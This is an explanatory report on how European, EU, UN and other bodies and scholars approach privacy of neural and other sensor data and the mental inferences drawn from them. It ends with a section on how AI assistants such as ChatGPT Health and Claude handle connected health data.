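The Council of Europe drafters want regulators to consider what someone could infer from neural data, alone or combined with other data such as social media posts. They single out four kinds of inference that may carry higher risks:

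- decoding what a person sees or the meaning of what they hear, read or think
- recognising emotions
- predicting neurological or psychiatric conditions
- predicting intentions, preferences or future behaviour

This list reflects how much harm an inference could do, regardless of how well it works. It includes emotion recognition, which decoders do poorly in people outside their training data.

A focus score does not clearly belong to any of the four kinds, since attention is not an emotion, an illness, an intention or the content of a thought. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could add attention. Until one does, a company that mainly sells a focus score could reasonably conclude that the extra safeguards don't apply to it.

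Square brackets in the draft mark wording that the committee had not settled. Under one alternative, neural data may be sensitive "depending on the context", while under another they are sensitive by nature. A company that records EEG only to score sleep would need extra safeguards under the stricter wording but might avoid them under the looser one. The stricter wording fits raw recordings better because they can reveal more than the wearer meant to share.

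Another bracketed passage would set the acceptable risk of errors affecting private life at zero, a standard no decoder could meet. Under the alternative, companies would keep reassessing the risk and suspend or restrict processing when it rises, which they could do.

### Advice to developers

Under the Council of Europe draft, developers should assess privacy risks before they design a product and keep the assessment up to date. The draft also proposes a "mental data protection impact assessment" focused on risks to the mind. When a system can decode or predict sensitive mental content, its developer should use the data only for a stated purpose, restrict access and accept independent oversight.

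These safeguards depend on what the system makes possible rather than what the company sells. This test is demanding for signal foundation models because companies can adapt them to many kinds of prediction. Read literally, the advice could apply to nearly every company that builds such a model from EEG data.

Developers should also encrypt recordings, delete them once they are no longer needed, commission independent audits and give people a way to complain. Any AI in the product should be explainable to users and regulators. But the chapter for developers does not say they should show how often an inference is right in people outside the training data, so someone could receive a detailed explanation of a mood score and still not know whether to believe it.

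The advice on vulnerable people is inconsistent. The drafters suggest that lawmakers prohibit neuromarketing, behavioural profiling and manipulation aimed at children or people with cognitive impairments, but they tell developers not to engage in such practices "without rigorous safeguards and legal basis". A company could read that as permission to go ahead once it had both.

A bracketed section on research proposes faster approval for low-risk studies that use anonymised data or equipment outside the body. But equipment outside the body is not necessarily low-risk. fMRI scanners can be used to recover the gist of a story from brain activity without surgery, and the draft states that technology used outside the body can be intrusive.

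### The legal force of the guidelines

The committee was still comparing several versions of the text in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026). The committee asked for a new draft by 18 June, gave delegations until 2 July to comment, and aimed to adopt the guidelines at its plenary in November. The February wording may therefore not be final.

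Guidelines like these explain how the committee interprets a treaty. Companies are legally bound by the national laws that put the treaty into effect, not by the guidelines, though the guidelines can influence courts and data protection authorities.

Most of the draft interprets Convention 108+, a modernised version of the 1981 treaty. Convention 108+ was not in force in June 2026. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova had just made the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). Until enough countries ratify it, the 1981 treaty still applies, alongside national and EU data protection law.

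### Language models that read sensor data

The same committee is also drafting guidelines on large language models, which deal more directly with watches and phones. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026) warn that these systems can combine text with location, movement and other sensor data to infer emotions, vulnerabilities and intentions, and that the risk is likely to grow as companies connect language models to wearables and neurotechnology. For example, if someone connects an assistant to their watch and calendar, the assistant could infer from late nights, a falling step count and cancelled plans that they feel low, even if they never mentioned it.

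According to the Council of Europe draft, a false statement that a model generates about an identifiable person can still be personal data. An assistant's wrong guess that a user was depressed could therefore breach the duty to keep personal data accurate, and the user could ask for a correction. Getting an inferred mood corrected would be harder than correcting a date of birth, because the company might reply that its model had detected something the user had not noticed.

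The drafters also insist that a risk assessment does not make processing lawful. If an assessment finds that a use is incompatible with the convention, the company should redesign it, stop it or not start it.

PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) describes a later draft, from August. Under that draft, systems should keep long-term memory off unless it serves a specified purpose, and companies should be able to find and delete personal data in every part of the memory. The draft also recognizes that a system can process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the request or the answer. An assistant that estimated a user's stress to plan their week, without telling them, would be an example. These guidelines, too, create no rights or duties beyond those in Convention 108+.

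### How the European Convention on Human Rights applies

In November 2025 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee held a workshop with the Council's human-rights and data protection committees on whether the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 member states, can deal with neurotechnology. The Council of Europe's *Report of the Rapporteurs Workshop on Human Rights and Neurotechnologies* (2026) summarises the speakers' views and is not official policy. It applies five articles of the convention to neurotechnology.

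| Article | Right | Application to neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Absolute ban on reading or altering the mind once the harm is severe enough; necessary treatment is not inhuman |
| 6 | Fair trial | No brain imaging that makes suspects incriminate themselves |
| 8 | Respect for private life | Protects mental integrity, mental privacy and control over neural data |
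| 9 | Freedom of thought | Scope and strength disputed |
| 10 | Freedom of expression | Includes a right not to reveal one's opinions |

Article 6 matters most for tests of hidden knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, has long distinguished between forcing suspects to speak and taking evidence such as blood, which exists independently of the suspect's will. The P300 brain wave is hard to classify because a suspect cannot choose whether to produce it, yet it appears only when the suspect's mind registers a picture as important. The Council of Europe rapporteurs would exclude information that depends on a suspect's "mental activity or will", which would probably rule out a forced P300 test. Recordings stored by a suspect's own headband are a harder case, because they exist before the police ask for them.

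Views also differ on when Article 8 begins to apply. Under one three-level proposal, lifestyle products whose effects the user expected and wanted would fall outside the article, misuse would fall under Article 8, and severe psychological harm would fall under Article 3. For example, a meditation headband that worked as advertised would raise no issue, but Article 8 would apply if its maker secretly sold the wearer's scores. Others argue that Article 8 protects a person's autonomy even when an intervention is harmless or beneficial, as when doctors successfully treat someone who had refused treatment.

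The second view suits mental inference better. A company can work out something private about a person without changing how they feel, and the person may never learn of it. A rule that applied only after harm occurred would miss many such cases.

### Why the rapporteurs found no gap

The Council of Europe rapporteurs conclude that European standards already cover neurotechnology, so there is "no normative void". The European Court of Human Rights treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a living instrument and has repeatedly applied it to technology that its drafters did not foresee. In its judgments, the court already recognises psychological integrity, personal autonomy and a protected inner sphere of thought. The convention also obliges governments to protect people from private companies, which develop most consumer neurotechnology.

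They see little need for new rights, which might duplicate existing ones or make them seem weaker. Critics of Chile's reform made a similar argument. A Council of Europe round table in 2021 had been slightly more open to the idea. It concluded that specific neurorights might become important, but that developing them then could be premature.

The conclusion is limited because the existing standards don't amount to usable rules. The court hears cases only after the event and as a last resort, so someone in Guido Girardi's position would first have to go through the national courts. It is also poorly suited to dealing with practices that affect everyone in a workplace or school, where people often cannot refuse to take part. The rapporteurs therefore want governments to legislate before such cases arise. They suggest that a ban on using neural data, with narrow exceptions, may be appropriate.

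### Is freedom of thought absolute?

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The European Court of Human Rights treats the right to hold a belief as absolute, but governments may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs. Judges have had little reason to define a thought, because until recently nobody could observe one directly.

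The Council of Europe report describes two views of what Article 9 protects. The narrower view is that it covers only thoughts that are serious, coherent and important enough, while Article 8 protects everything else in the mind. Article 9 would then cover a political conviction, but probably not a passing irritation with a colleague. The broader view is that Article 9 protects the whole process of thinking, whatever its quality, and forbids any method of extracting a thought that the person has not decided to express.

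The more of the mind a right covers, the harder it is to keep that right absolute. Suppose an aviation authority wanted to screen pilots for suicidal intentions with an EEG test that worked. If Article 9 protects every thought absolutely, the authority could not use the test, however many lives it might save. Under a qualified right, a court would weigh passengers' safety against the pilots' privacy.

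Under one proposed compromise, Article 9 would protect against a wide range of interference, including manipulation and the exposure of thoughts, but courts could balance that protection against legitimate aims. Article 3 would absolutely prohibit the worst cases, such as forced thought extraction and coercive brain stimulation.

This would be workable, but it could give people's inner thoughts less protection than the traditional reading of Article 9 seems to. Under Article 3, a person has to show severe suffering or degradation, and a quick, painless scan might not meet that threshold. A government could then argue that the scan fell under Article 9 and that its aims justified it. The narrower position avoids that problem for serious beliefs, but someone would have to examine a thought to decide whether it was protected from examination.

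The dispute remains open. In June 2026 the bioethics committee agreed to bring its conclusions on Article 9 to the attention of other committees, especially the one on human rights, according to the Council of Europe's *9th meeting Report* (2026).

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators were worried about the imbalance of power in those settings. They also doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The weak results from EEG and heart rate are consistent with that doubt.

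The act does not ban systems intended for medical or safety reasons. It also distinguishes emotions, such as happiness, anger and shame, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue. Because the ban does not cover fatigue, a camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep does not need the safety exception.

Stress is harder to classify because it is partly a feeling and partly a bodily state. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission says employers may not justify monitoring general stress levels as a health or safety measure, or use emotion recognition systems to look for burnout or depression. It interprets safety as protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud. The Commission also applies the ban to job applicants. On both points, its reading appears stricter than California's ban for employers.

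| Use by an employer or school | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| EEG headband that estimates whether workers are angry or happy | Banned |
| Camera that detects drowsiness in drivers | Not covered |
| AI model that monitors workers' stress from watch data | Banned on the Commission's reading |
| Emotion recognition used to judge students' interest and attention | Banned on the Commission's reading |
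| Eye tracking used only to detect cheating in an online exam | Not covered |
| Software that infers emotions from the words of a message | Not covered on the Commission's reading |

The last row follows from the Commission's view that the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. The act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Brain activity, pulse and skin conductance are physiological, so EEG and watch data seem to qualify.

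The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data can identify someone. A company could object that the act's preamble refers to the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which covers only data that can confirm who someone is. Given the act's own wording, this objection is weaker than the similar one under Colorado's law. A system can also infer emotions without identifying anyone, so adding the requirement would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

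Two other limits could matter more. The ban covers only AI systems, and the act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The ban might therefore not cover a stress score from a fixed formula, like Garmin's, even though it would cover a trained model that produced the same number. The ban also mentions only emotions, although the act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. An employer that used gaze to predict which workers meant to resign might avoid the ban but would still be subject to the act's rules for high-risk systems.

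Outside work and education, the act permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk. For example, a company may sell a mood headband to consumers if it meets requirements such as risk management and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, but it did not propose lifting the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education.

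### Recommendations from UNESCO, the OECD and the UN

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology on 5 November 2025. The standard covers medical and consumer devices that interact directly with the nervous system, according to The DPO Centre's *Life Sciences Newsletter Nov 25* (2025). CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* says the standard urges governments to protect mental privacy in national law and to prevent misuse by businesses and employers. A watch that measures only the pulse probably falls outside the standard's scope, even if someone uses its readings to infer something private.

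Two advisory texts followed in autumn 2026. In September the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, on the combination of neurotechnology and AI. In October the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a paper on governing neural data. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that specialists in data protection and in neurotechnology developed the paper together.

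In a report dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that governments prohibit compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in the justice system, including courts, police and prisons. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) lists brain-based lie detection, predictive tools, and decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. The word "claim" means that the prohibition would apply whether or not a decoder worked.

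Guterres would still allow neurotechnology in justice settings with free, informed and revocable consent, but that condition would be hard to meet in practice. For example, a prisoner might agree to wear a monitoring headset in exchange for early release. They could withdraw consent later, but would risk going back to prison.

The report also covers recordings that people make for their own purposes. Signals from a gaming headset or wellness device could one day be used against the owner in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). A ban on forced brain scans would not prevent this, since the police could ask the manufacturer for recordings it already held. Guterres therefore asks governments to set clear limits on how long companies may keep neural data and who they may share it with. In early 2027, a committee of experts is due to give the UN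 Human Rights Council more detailed guidelines on applying existing human rights to neurotechnology.

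## Should rules follow the signal, the inference or the use?

Chile's constitution protects information because it comes from the brain. The Council of Europe's draft also covers conclusions about the mind drawn from other sources, and the EU bans some inferences in particular places. The best approach depends on what is wrong with a mental inference. Rules on use deal best with harms such as losing a job, because they apply whichever sensor a company chose. But they do little for someone who simply didn't want others to know. Raw brain recordings also need some protection of their own, because future decoders may extract more from them.

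### What is wrong with a mental inference?

Suppose Ana shares her watch data with colleagues for an office fitness challenge. One of them, Tom, gives the data to an AI model and asks how she is doing. The model correctly infers that she is depressed, which she had not told anyone at work.

One explanation of what went wrong is that Ana lost control over her inner life. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) start from Alan Westin's definition of privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. They add that privacy is an ability as well as a right, because people normally filter what they reveal. Most brain signals get past that filter because people can't consciously control them, and the same is true of Ana's pulse. The legal scholar Nita Farahany defends a related idea, cognitive liberty.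 *Neurorights*, a 2026 review, defines it as self-determination over one's mental processes.

If control is what matters, Tom wronged Ana as soon as he found out, even if he never acts on it. If the model had been wrong, he would have learned nothing about her mind, so it is less clear what she would have lost. But the right that Ienca and Andorno propose also covers brain recordings themselves, so anyone who took hers without permission would violate it, whatever they concluded from them.

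Control can't be the whole explanation. Colleagues do nothing wrong when they notice that someone looks exhausted. Ana also chose to share her data, so a company could argue that she had exercised her control. Levin (2023) calls the idea that privacy means control a long-standing fallacy, which suits technology companies because it makes each person responsible for their own privacy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity handles both cases better. Under this theory, information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Ana can tell her doctor in confidence that she feels depressed, but the doctor can't pass this on to her manager. She gave her colleagues step counts for a game, and Tom inferred health information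 from them. The game didn't allow that use of her data, so he broke its norms even if he keeps the result to himself or the result is false.

New technologies often have no settled norms, and people can get used to bad ones. If employers had scored workers' stress for ten years, many workers might expect it. Nissenbaum therefore judges a practice by the purposes and values of its setting as well as by custom, but employers and workers may disagree about what a workplace is for.

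Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt focus on whether the conclusion is justified. Their proposal, which Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) introduces with examples such as depression inferred from the use of Facebook and Twitter, would apply to inferences that damage privacy or reputation. It would also apply to predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

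- why the data are an acceptable basis for it
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

A true conclusion can fail this test. In a group like its study participants, more than half the people Google's watch model flagged for depressive symptoms would not have them. If Tom's model is no more accurate, being right about Ana doesn't make its inference reasonable. A reliable method can also produce a false conclusion. The company could have justified that inference in advance, but Ana could still challenge it. Whether an unused inference needs justifying depends on whether it damages privacy just by existing.

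A rule requiring only accuracy would not protect Ana from a perfect depression test. She would have to argue that watch data are not an acceptable basis for inferring depression, or that a colleague has no acceptable purpose for inferring it. To support either argument, she would need something like Nissenbaum's norms or a right to control what others know about her.

The last account concerns only how the inference is used. Tom might be a manager who gives Ana's project to someone else because of the inference, or an advertiser might time its offers for evenings when she feels low. If nobody uses the inference, there is no discrimination or manipulation to object to, though Ana might reasonably fear them. If she loses the project because of a false inference, she has still suffered discrimination. This account is incomplete, because most people think it wrong to read a colleague's diary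 in secret, even if the reader never mentions it.

| What is wrong | Still wrong if nobody uses the inference? | Still wrong if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lost control over her inner life | Yes | Less clearly |
| Information went where it did not belong | Yes | Yes, if the data served a purpose the setting did not allow |
| The conclusion was unjustified | If it damages privacy or reputation | Usually, though a sound method can err |
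| Discrimination or manipulation followed | No | Yes |

Contextual integrity fits Ana's case best, because it explains why Tom may notice her tired face but may not run her step counts through a depression model. The four accounts are compatible, though, and an employer who secretly used a poor decoder to choose whom to dismiss would be acting wrongly under all of them.

### Do brain data need new rights?

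The argument for neurorights has three premises: brain data are special, existing rights don't cover them, and new rights would. In 2017, Ienca and Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Rafael Yuste's group later proposed five rights, which inspired Chile's reform. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) criticises those five and asks their supporters to stop lobbying for them.

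**Are brain data special?** Ienca and Andorno point out that brain signals can identify people and that a device may record them without the person's awareness. They also describe an "inception problem": the law can usually protect information separately from its source, such as a letter separately from its writer, but brain data are hard to separate from the person's own neural activity. They therefore want the law to protect that activity as well as any record of it.

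Bublitz calls this kind of thinking neuroexceptionalism. He argues that brain data is probably not very different from search histories, location records, bank data or health data. He also objects to neuroessentialism, the assumption that the real explanation of thought and behaviour always lies in the brain. He thinks that assumption may be useful in a laboratory but is a poor basis for public policy.

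The evidence on consumer devices mostly supports Bublitz. Headset movements can identify people too, nobody fully controls their pulse, and a watch may reveal more about depression than a headband does. Even laboratory EEG results fall well short of the claim in Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's *Mental privacy* that consumer scalp devices can infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation.

Implants have decoded sentences that people only imagined, which no watch can do. In 2022, Bublitz suspected that such technologies would not cause widespread human rights concerns for another decade. Research on implants and fMRI has moved quickly since then, though both still depend on cooperative participants. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that brain data have unique features that create risks other technological mind-reading does not. It treats this as only the first step, because existing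 rules might be able to deal with those risks.

**Do existing rights leave a gap?** Yuste's group argued that the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no provisions for neurotechnology because its drafters could hardly have imagined it. Bublitz agrees that they could hardly have imagined it, but he rejects the conclusion that the declaration doesn't provide for it. Like the Council of Europe's rapporteurs, he expects courts to apply general rights to cases nobody foresaw. He thinks the general right to privacy already includes mental privacy, and he cites an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis said that the common law normally lets people decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

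Ienca and Andorno concede that existing privacy law could in principle cover data decoded from the brain. They object that it protects information people have already recorded or shared, but not the neural activity behind it. Their objection has some force, but the gap they identify is much narrower than a complete absence of protection.

A new name for the right doesn't settle the harder questions about how strong the protection is. Ienca and Andorno think a court might be justified in ordering a painless brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime, although they worry about forced self-incrimination. They quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who would make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", even against a court order. Ienca and Andorno and Wolpe could all support a right to mental privacy and still disagree about whether a court may order such a scan.

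**Would new rights help?** Bublitz judges the five proposals by criteria that the human rights scholar Philip Alston published in 1984. Among other things, a new right should protect a fundamental value, add to existing law without repeating it, be able to win wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Bublitz finds the rights to personal identity and free will too vague, and argues that a right to mental privacy would repeat an existing one. Bublitz also argues that people disagree too much about mental enhancement for a universal right to it, and that a right to protection from algorithmic bias is too narrow because human bias can be worse.

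He also warns that every new right has drawbacks. Strict control of brain data might obstruct medical research, and a strong right to mental privacy might keep useful evidence out of court. If every important interest became a human right, governments might take all human rights less seriously. He would rather amend ordinary law, for example by adding brain data to the list of sensitive data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already includes genetic data.

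Supporters have several replies. According to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, Ienca and Andorno argued that their four rights meet Alston's criteria. That would not justify the five rights Bublitz criticised, which are different and more loosely worded. The 2026 *Neurorights* review reports that some scholars prefer to see neurorights as existing human rights, rethought for new technology. This answers the objection that neurorights repeat existing rights, but gives up much of the claim that they are new. Sciena's *We must expand human rights to cover neurotechnology* argues that society shouldn't wait until harmful misuse has reached the public. This is a good reason to act early, but not a reason to choose a human right over an ordinary law.

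*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* calls for laws written specifically for brain data, like those legislators have written for genetic data, but does not insist on a new human right. It accepts the label of neuroexceptionalism. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* raises a different objection to new rights. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished claims, which impose duties on other people, from privileges, which only mean that a person has no duty to do otherwise. The paper treats mental integrity and cognitive liberty as privileges. If mental privacy were one too, Ana would have no duty to tell Tom about her depression, but Tom would not automatically have a duty to refrain from inferring it.

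The two camps are closer than they appear. Bublitz, Ienca and Farahany all co-wrote *Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023), which maps the ethical and legal foundations of neurorights. Ienca and Farahany have since argued against laws that protect only neural data, which weakens the premise that brain data are special. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to design ordinary rules.

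### Rules that follow the signal

Suppose a company estimates how anxious workers are and sells the scores to their employers. It could use an EEG headband, a smartwatch, or the speed and pauses of their typing. A score from any of these could lead an employer to deny someone a promotion, even if it weren't very accurate.

A source-based rule protects the score if it comes from the brain, so it covers the headband but usually not the watch or the keyboard. Its main advantage is that a regulator can normally tell whether a device records brain activity without knowing what the company does with the recordings. It also protects recordings before anyone knows what they contain, which matters because a company can store EEG today and run a better decoder on it in five years.

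But the worker loses the same promotion whichever device the company used. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) observe in *Beyond neural data* that Colorado's legislators wanted to protect neural data because they can reveal health, emotions and mental states, a reason that applies equally to eye tracking. They also report that Colorado's original definition of biological data was not limited to data used for identification, but lobbying narrowed it. Victory similarly points out that heart rate, breathing, sweating and speech together might reveal more about someone's emotions than a direct recording of the nervous system.

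Legislators can respond by covering signals from more of the nervous system. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticises definitions that leave out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord, though he considers neural data protection far from sufficient even when it includes them. But covering all nerves, as Colorado does, makes it hard to exclude typing.

Another response is to count other signals as neural because of what they reveal. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) says that UNESCO uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from technologies such as eye tracking, heart rate monitoring and facial expression analysis. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that some US bills expressly include information derived from behaviour and other non-neural sources, while others exclude it. A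 law that counts typing as neural because it reveals anxiety no longer follows the signal in any useful sense.

### Rules that follow the inference

Magee and colleagues propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data and data from other biometric sensors that someone could process to infer mental states. They divide those states into cognitive (thinking and understanding), affective (feeling) and conative (wanting and intending). Governments could add the category to the sensitive data in existing privacy laws. Places without such laws could adopt a minimum standard with four parts: informed consent, limits on collection and purpose, rights to see and correct data, and security.

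Little in that standard would be new to most countries and states. Of 23 jurisdictions in a survey that Magee and colleagues cite, 17 require both notice and prior consent for sensitive data, 22 limit what data can be collected and for what purposes, 22 give people rights over their data, and all 23 require data security. Company practice is further from the standard. Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain–computer interfaces, headsets and fitness wearables, and found that six reserved the right to use personal data for marketing.

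This proposal would cover the anxiety scores from both the headband and the watch, but it may not cover typing. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, so it might count as biometric, but a keyboard is not a biosensor in the ordinary sense. A broader category, "mental data", includes any data that someone can process to infer a mental state, so it would cover both typing rhythm and the words typed. Magee and colleagues chose the narrower category because it gives companies and courts a clearer standard, but a company might avoid the rule by switching from a watch to a keyboard.

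One of their privacy measures also fits this example badly. They suggest that companies could limit what they collect by keeping only an inference and not the raw signal. The company could then no longer search the recordings for other secrets, but it would still have the anxiety score, which is what the employer wants.

*Beyond neural data* (Pintarelli and Oxley, 2025) also supports this approach, calling for protection from inferences about people's mental states and health across different technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that don't single out neural devices. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Magee and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

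The main difficulty is that almost any data can support a mental inference. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) cites a 2012 report that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, and an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes such as health, religion and political views. A law that protects all data that could reveal sensitive facts could therefore end up covering all purchase records.

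Solove argues that companies keep discovering new inferences, so no legislator can list in advance which data are harmless. His argument doesn't depend on high accuracy, and some of the results he cites are less impressive than they sound. One study inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy, which is hard to judge without knowing how many of the users took drugs.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either. Customers who read in a privacy notice that a shop records their purchases still can't know what a future model will infer from those records. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) likewise argues that, with neurotechnology, agreeing to data collection may mean little when a system draws probabilistic conclusions about the mind that people don't fully understand or control.

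Magee and colleagues reply that a broad category is manageable. Laws on biometric identification have similar unclear cases, and regulators can publish guidance on which types of data count. Such guidance would work reasonably well for sensors, because there is a limited number of kinds, but less well for typing, purchases and messages, where a new model could make last year's guidance obsolete.

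A more promising answer is to protect the data only when someone draws the inference. Delaware's new law takes roughly this approach for the traits on its list. Under such a rule, typing data would fall under the stricter requirements only once a company used it to estimate anxiety. But a company may never produce an anxiety score. Its advertising system could use typing patterns to predict who buys sleeping pills at 2 a.m. and show them more advertisements, without creating a label that a regulator could find. Solove sees no easy solution and thinks personal data law needs a complete rethink.

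### Rules that follow the use

A use-based rule would cover all three devices equally. It would leave the typing data unregulated but forbid the employer to base promotions on an anxiety estimate. José M. Muñoz argues in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) that such rules can protect the people whose data researchers use without halting research. Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Guido Girardi against Emotiv, focuses mainly on basic research. Researchers share brain recordings across borders, and a rule based on source can burden a laboratory studying sleep as much as a company scoring workers. Victory also advises legislators to say clearly which uses or outcomes worry them.

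Use-based rules also leave people free to learn about themselves. A worker could use her own watch to check whether she seems anxious, but her employer could not buy the result. This fits contextual integrity better than a single rule for all anxiety scores would.

| Rule | EEG | Watch | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect brain recordings | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protect cognitive biometric data | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
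| Protect data when someone infers anxiety from them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ban employers from using anxiety estimates in promotions | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Rules on use apply late. By the time an employer misuses a score, the company has already collected the data and drawn the inference, and thieves or the police may obtain both. Misuse is also hard to prove, because an employer can always give another reason for refusing a promotion. And legislators who list forbidden uses will miss some.

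Part of the answer is to act earlier in settings where misuse is likely. The EU and California restrict inferring emotions at work, so their rules apply before an employer makes a bad decision. This combines a rule about inferences with a rule about who may use them. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a duty to justify important inferences beforehand, which would also leave a record for a worker to challenge. Neither measure protects stored recordings from a future decoder, so rules on security and deletion would still have to follow the signal.

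Legislators can therefore combine these designs. The best combination is probably to restrict harmful uses whatever the data, ban certain inferences where people can't freely refuse, and set stricter limits on storing raw brain recordings, especially those from implants. This would be more complicated than a law covering only neural data, but a company couldn't avoid it by switching from a brain-sensing headband to a watch.

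It still wouldn't do much about Tom, because privacy laws mostly bind organisations, and he is a curious colleague who never used what he learned. Whether he learns it at all may depend on how the AI model answers him.

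## What do AI assistants do with such data now?

Tom, the curious colleague with Ana's watch data, could look for signs of depression in it without special software. General-purpose assistants now read months of sleep and heart-rate records and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They are useful for plotting trends, but most models get many harder questions about wearable data wrong. One journalist who asked ChatGPT the same question repeatedly got grades ranging from F to B. The makers' terms for these features limit what the companies do with the data but are much less specific about which conclusions an assistant may draw.

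### Three ways an assistant gets the data

The simplest way for a user to give an assistant brain or body data is to upload a file or connect a health app. The assistant then usually receives daily or hourly figures, such as resting heart rate and minutes of sleep, instead of the raw signal.

A developer can also feed the assistant a decoder's output. Suppose a company sells an EEG headband with a built-in coach. Its app could send a language model the wearer's focus score every few minutes, with instructions to offer encouragement when the score drops. The model would receive the score but not the recording, so it couldn't distinguish a lapse in attention from a slipped electrode unless the developer also sent information about signal quality.

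In the third arrangement, an agent analyses the recordings itself by writing and running code. *HiMe* (2026) describes one such agent for wearable data. The raw record is too long to fit in a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the agent uses tools to access the data. It decides what is worth analysing and explains what it finds.

An agent that can write this code could also train a new decoder if someone gave it labelled recordings. The agent might repeat mistakes that human researchers make, such as putting the same person's EEG in both the training and test data. A user who saw only the final accuracy would have no reason to doubt it.

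HiMe runs on the user's own hardware, so companies don't get the record, and none of them can notice whose data the agent is analysing.

### Health features in late 2026

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On 23 July it opened the feature to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation. OpenAI said it did this because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature reached Android in November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026).

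Users can connect Apple Health, Android's Health Connect and many US medical records to ChatGPT. Data from other devices, such as Garmin watches and Oura rings, can reach it through the two phone apps. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, warns that some proprietary scores may not transfer. ChatGPT might therefore receive the heart rate from a watch without the manufacturer's stress score, and have to estimate stress itself if the user asks about it.

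OpenAI has changed some of the terms since the July launch.

| | July 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Web and iPhone | Also Android and desktop |
| Default permission | ChatGPT asks before using health data | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Data the user syncs | OpenAI does not train models on them | Same |
| Conversations that use those data | OpenAI does not train models on them, whatever the user's settings | OpenAI may train models on them, depending on the user's settings |

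OpenAI changed the default permission for new connections in September. The new default probably lets ChatGPT read health data without asking each time, because a more restrictive option in the same menu allows only reading. Users can still choose "Always ask".

The change in the last row matters more for mental inference. OpenAI can now also use "content derived from" connected data to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. If ChatGPT reads a month of heart rates and tells the user that they seem to be under strain, OpenAI may use that conclusion for training, although it does not use the heart rates themselves. Users who object can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

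Conclusions can also outlast the data behind them. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT wrote about the data stays in the conversation until the user deletes it. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. A remark about a user's poor sleep could therefore influence an answer about their career months later.

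Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude in January 2026. They include Apple Health, Health Connect and two services, HealthEx and Function, that supply medical records and laboratory results. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they were available to US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Users have to opt in, and they choose what to share.

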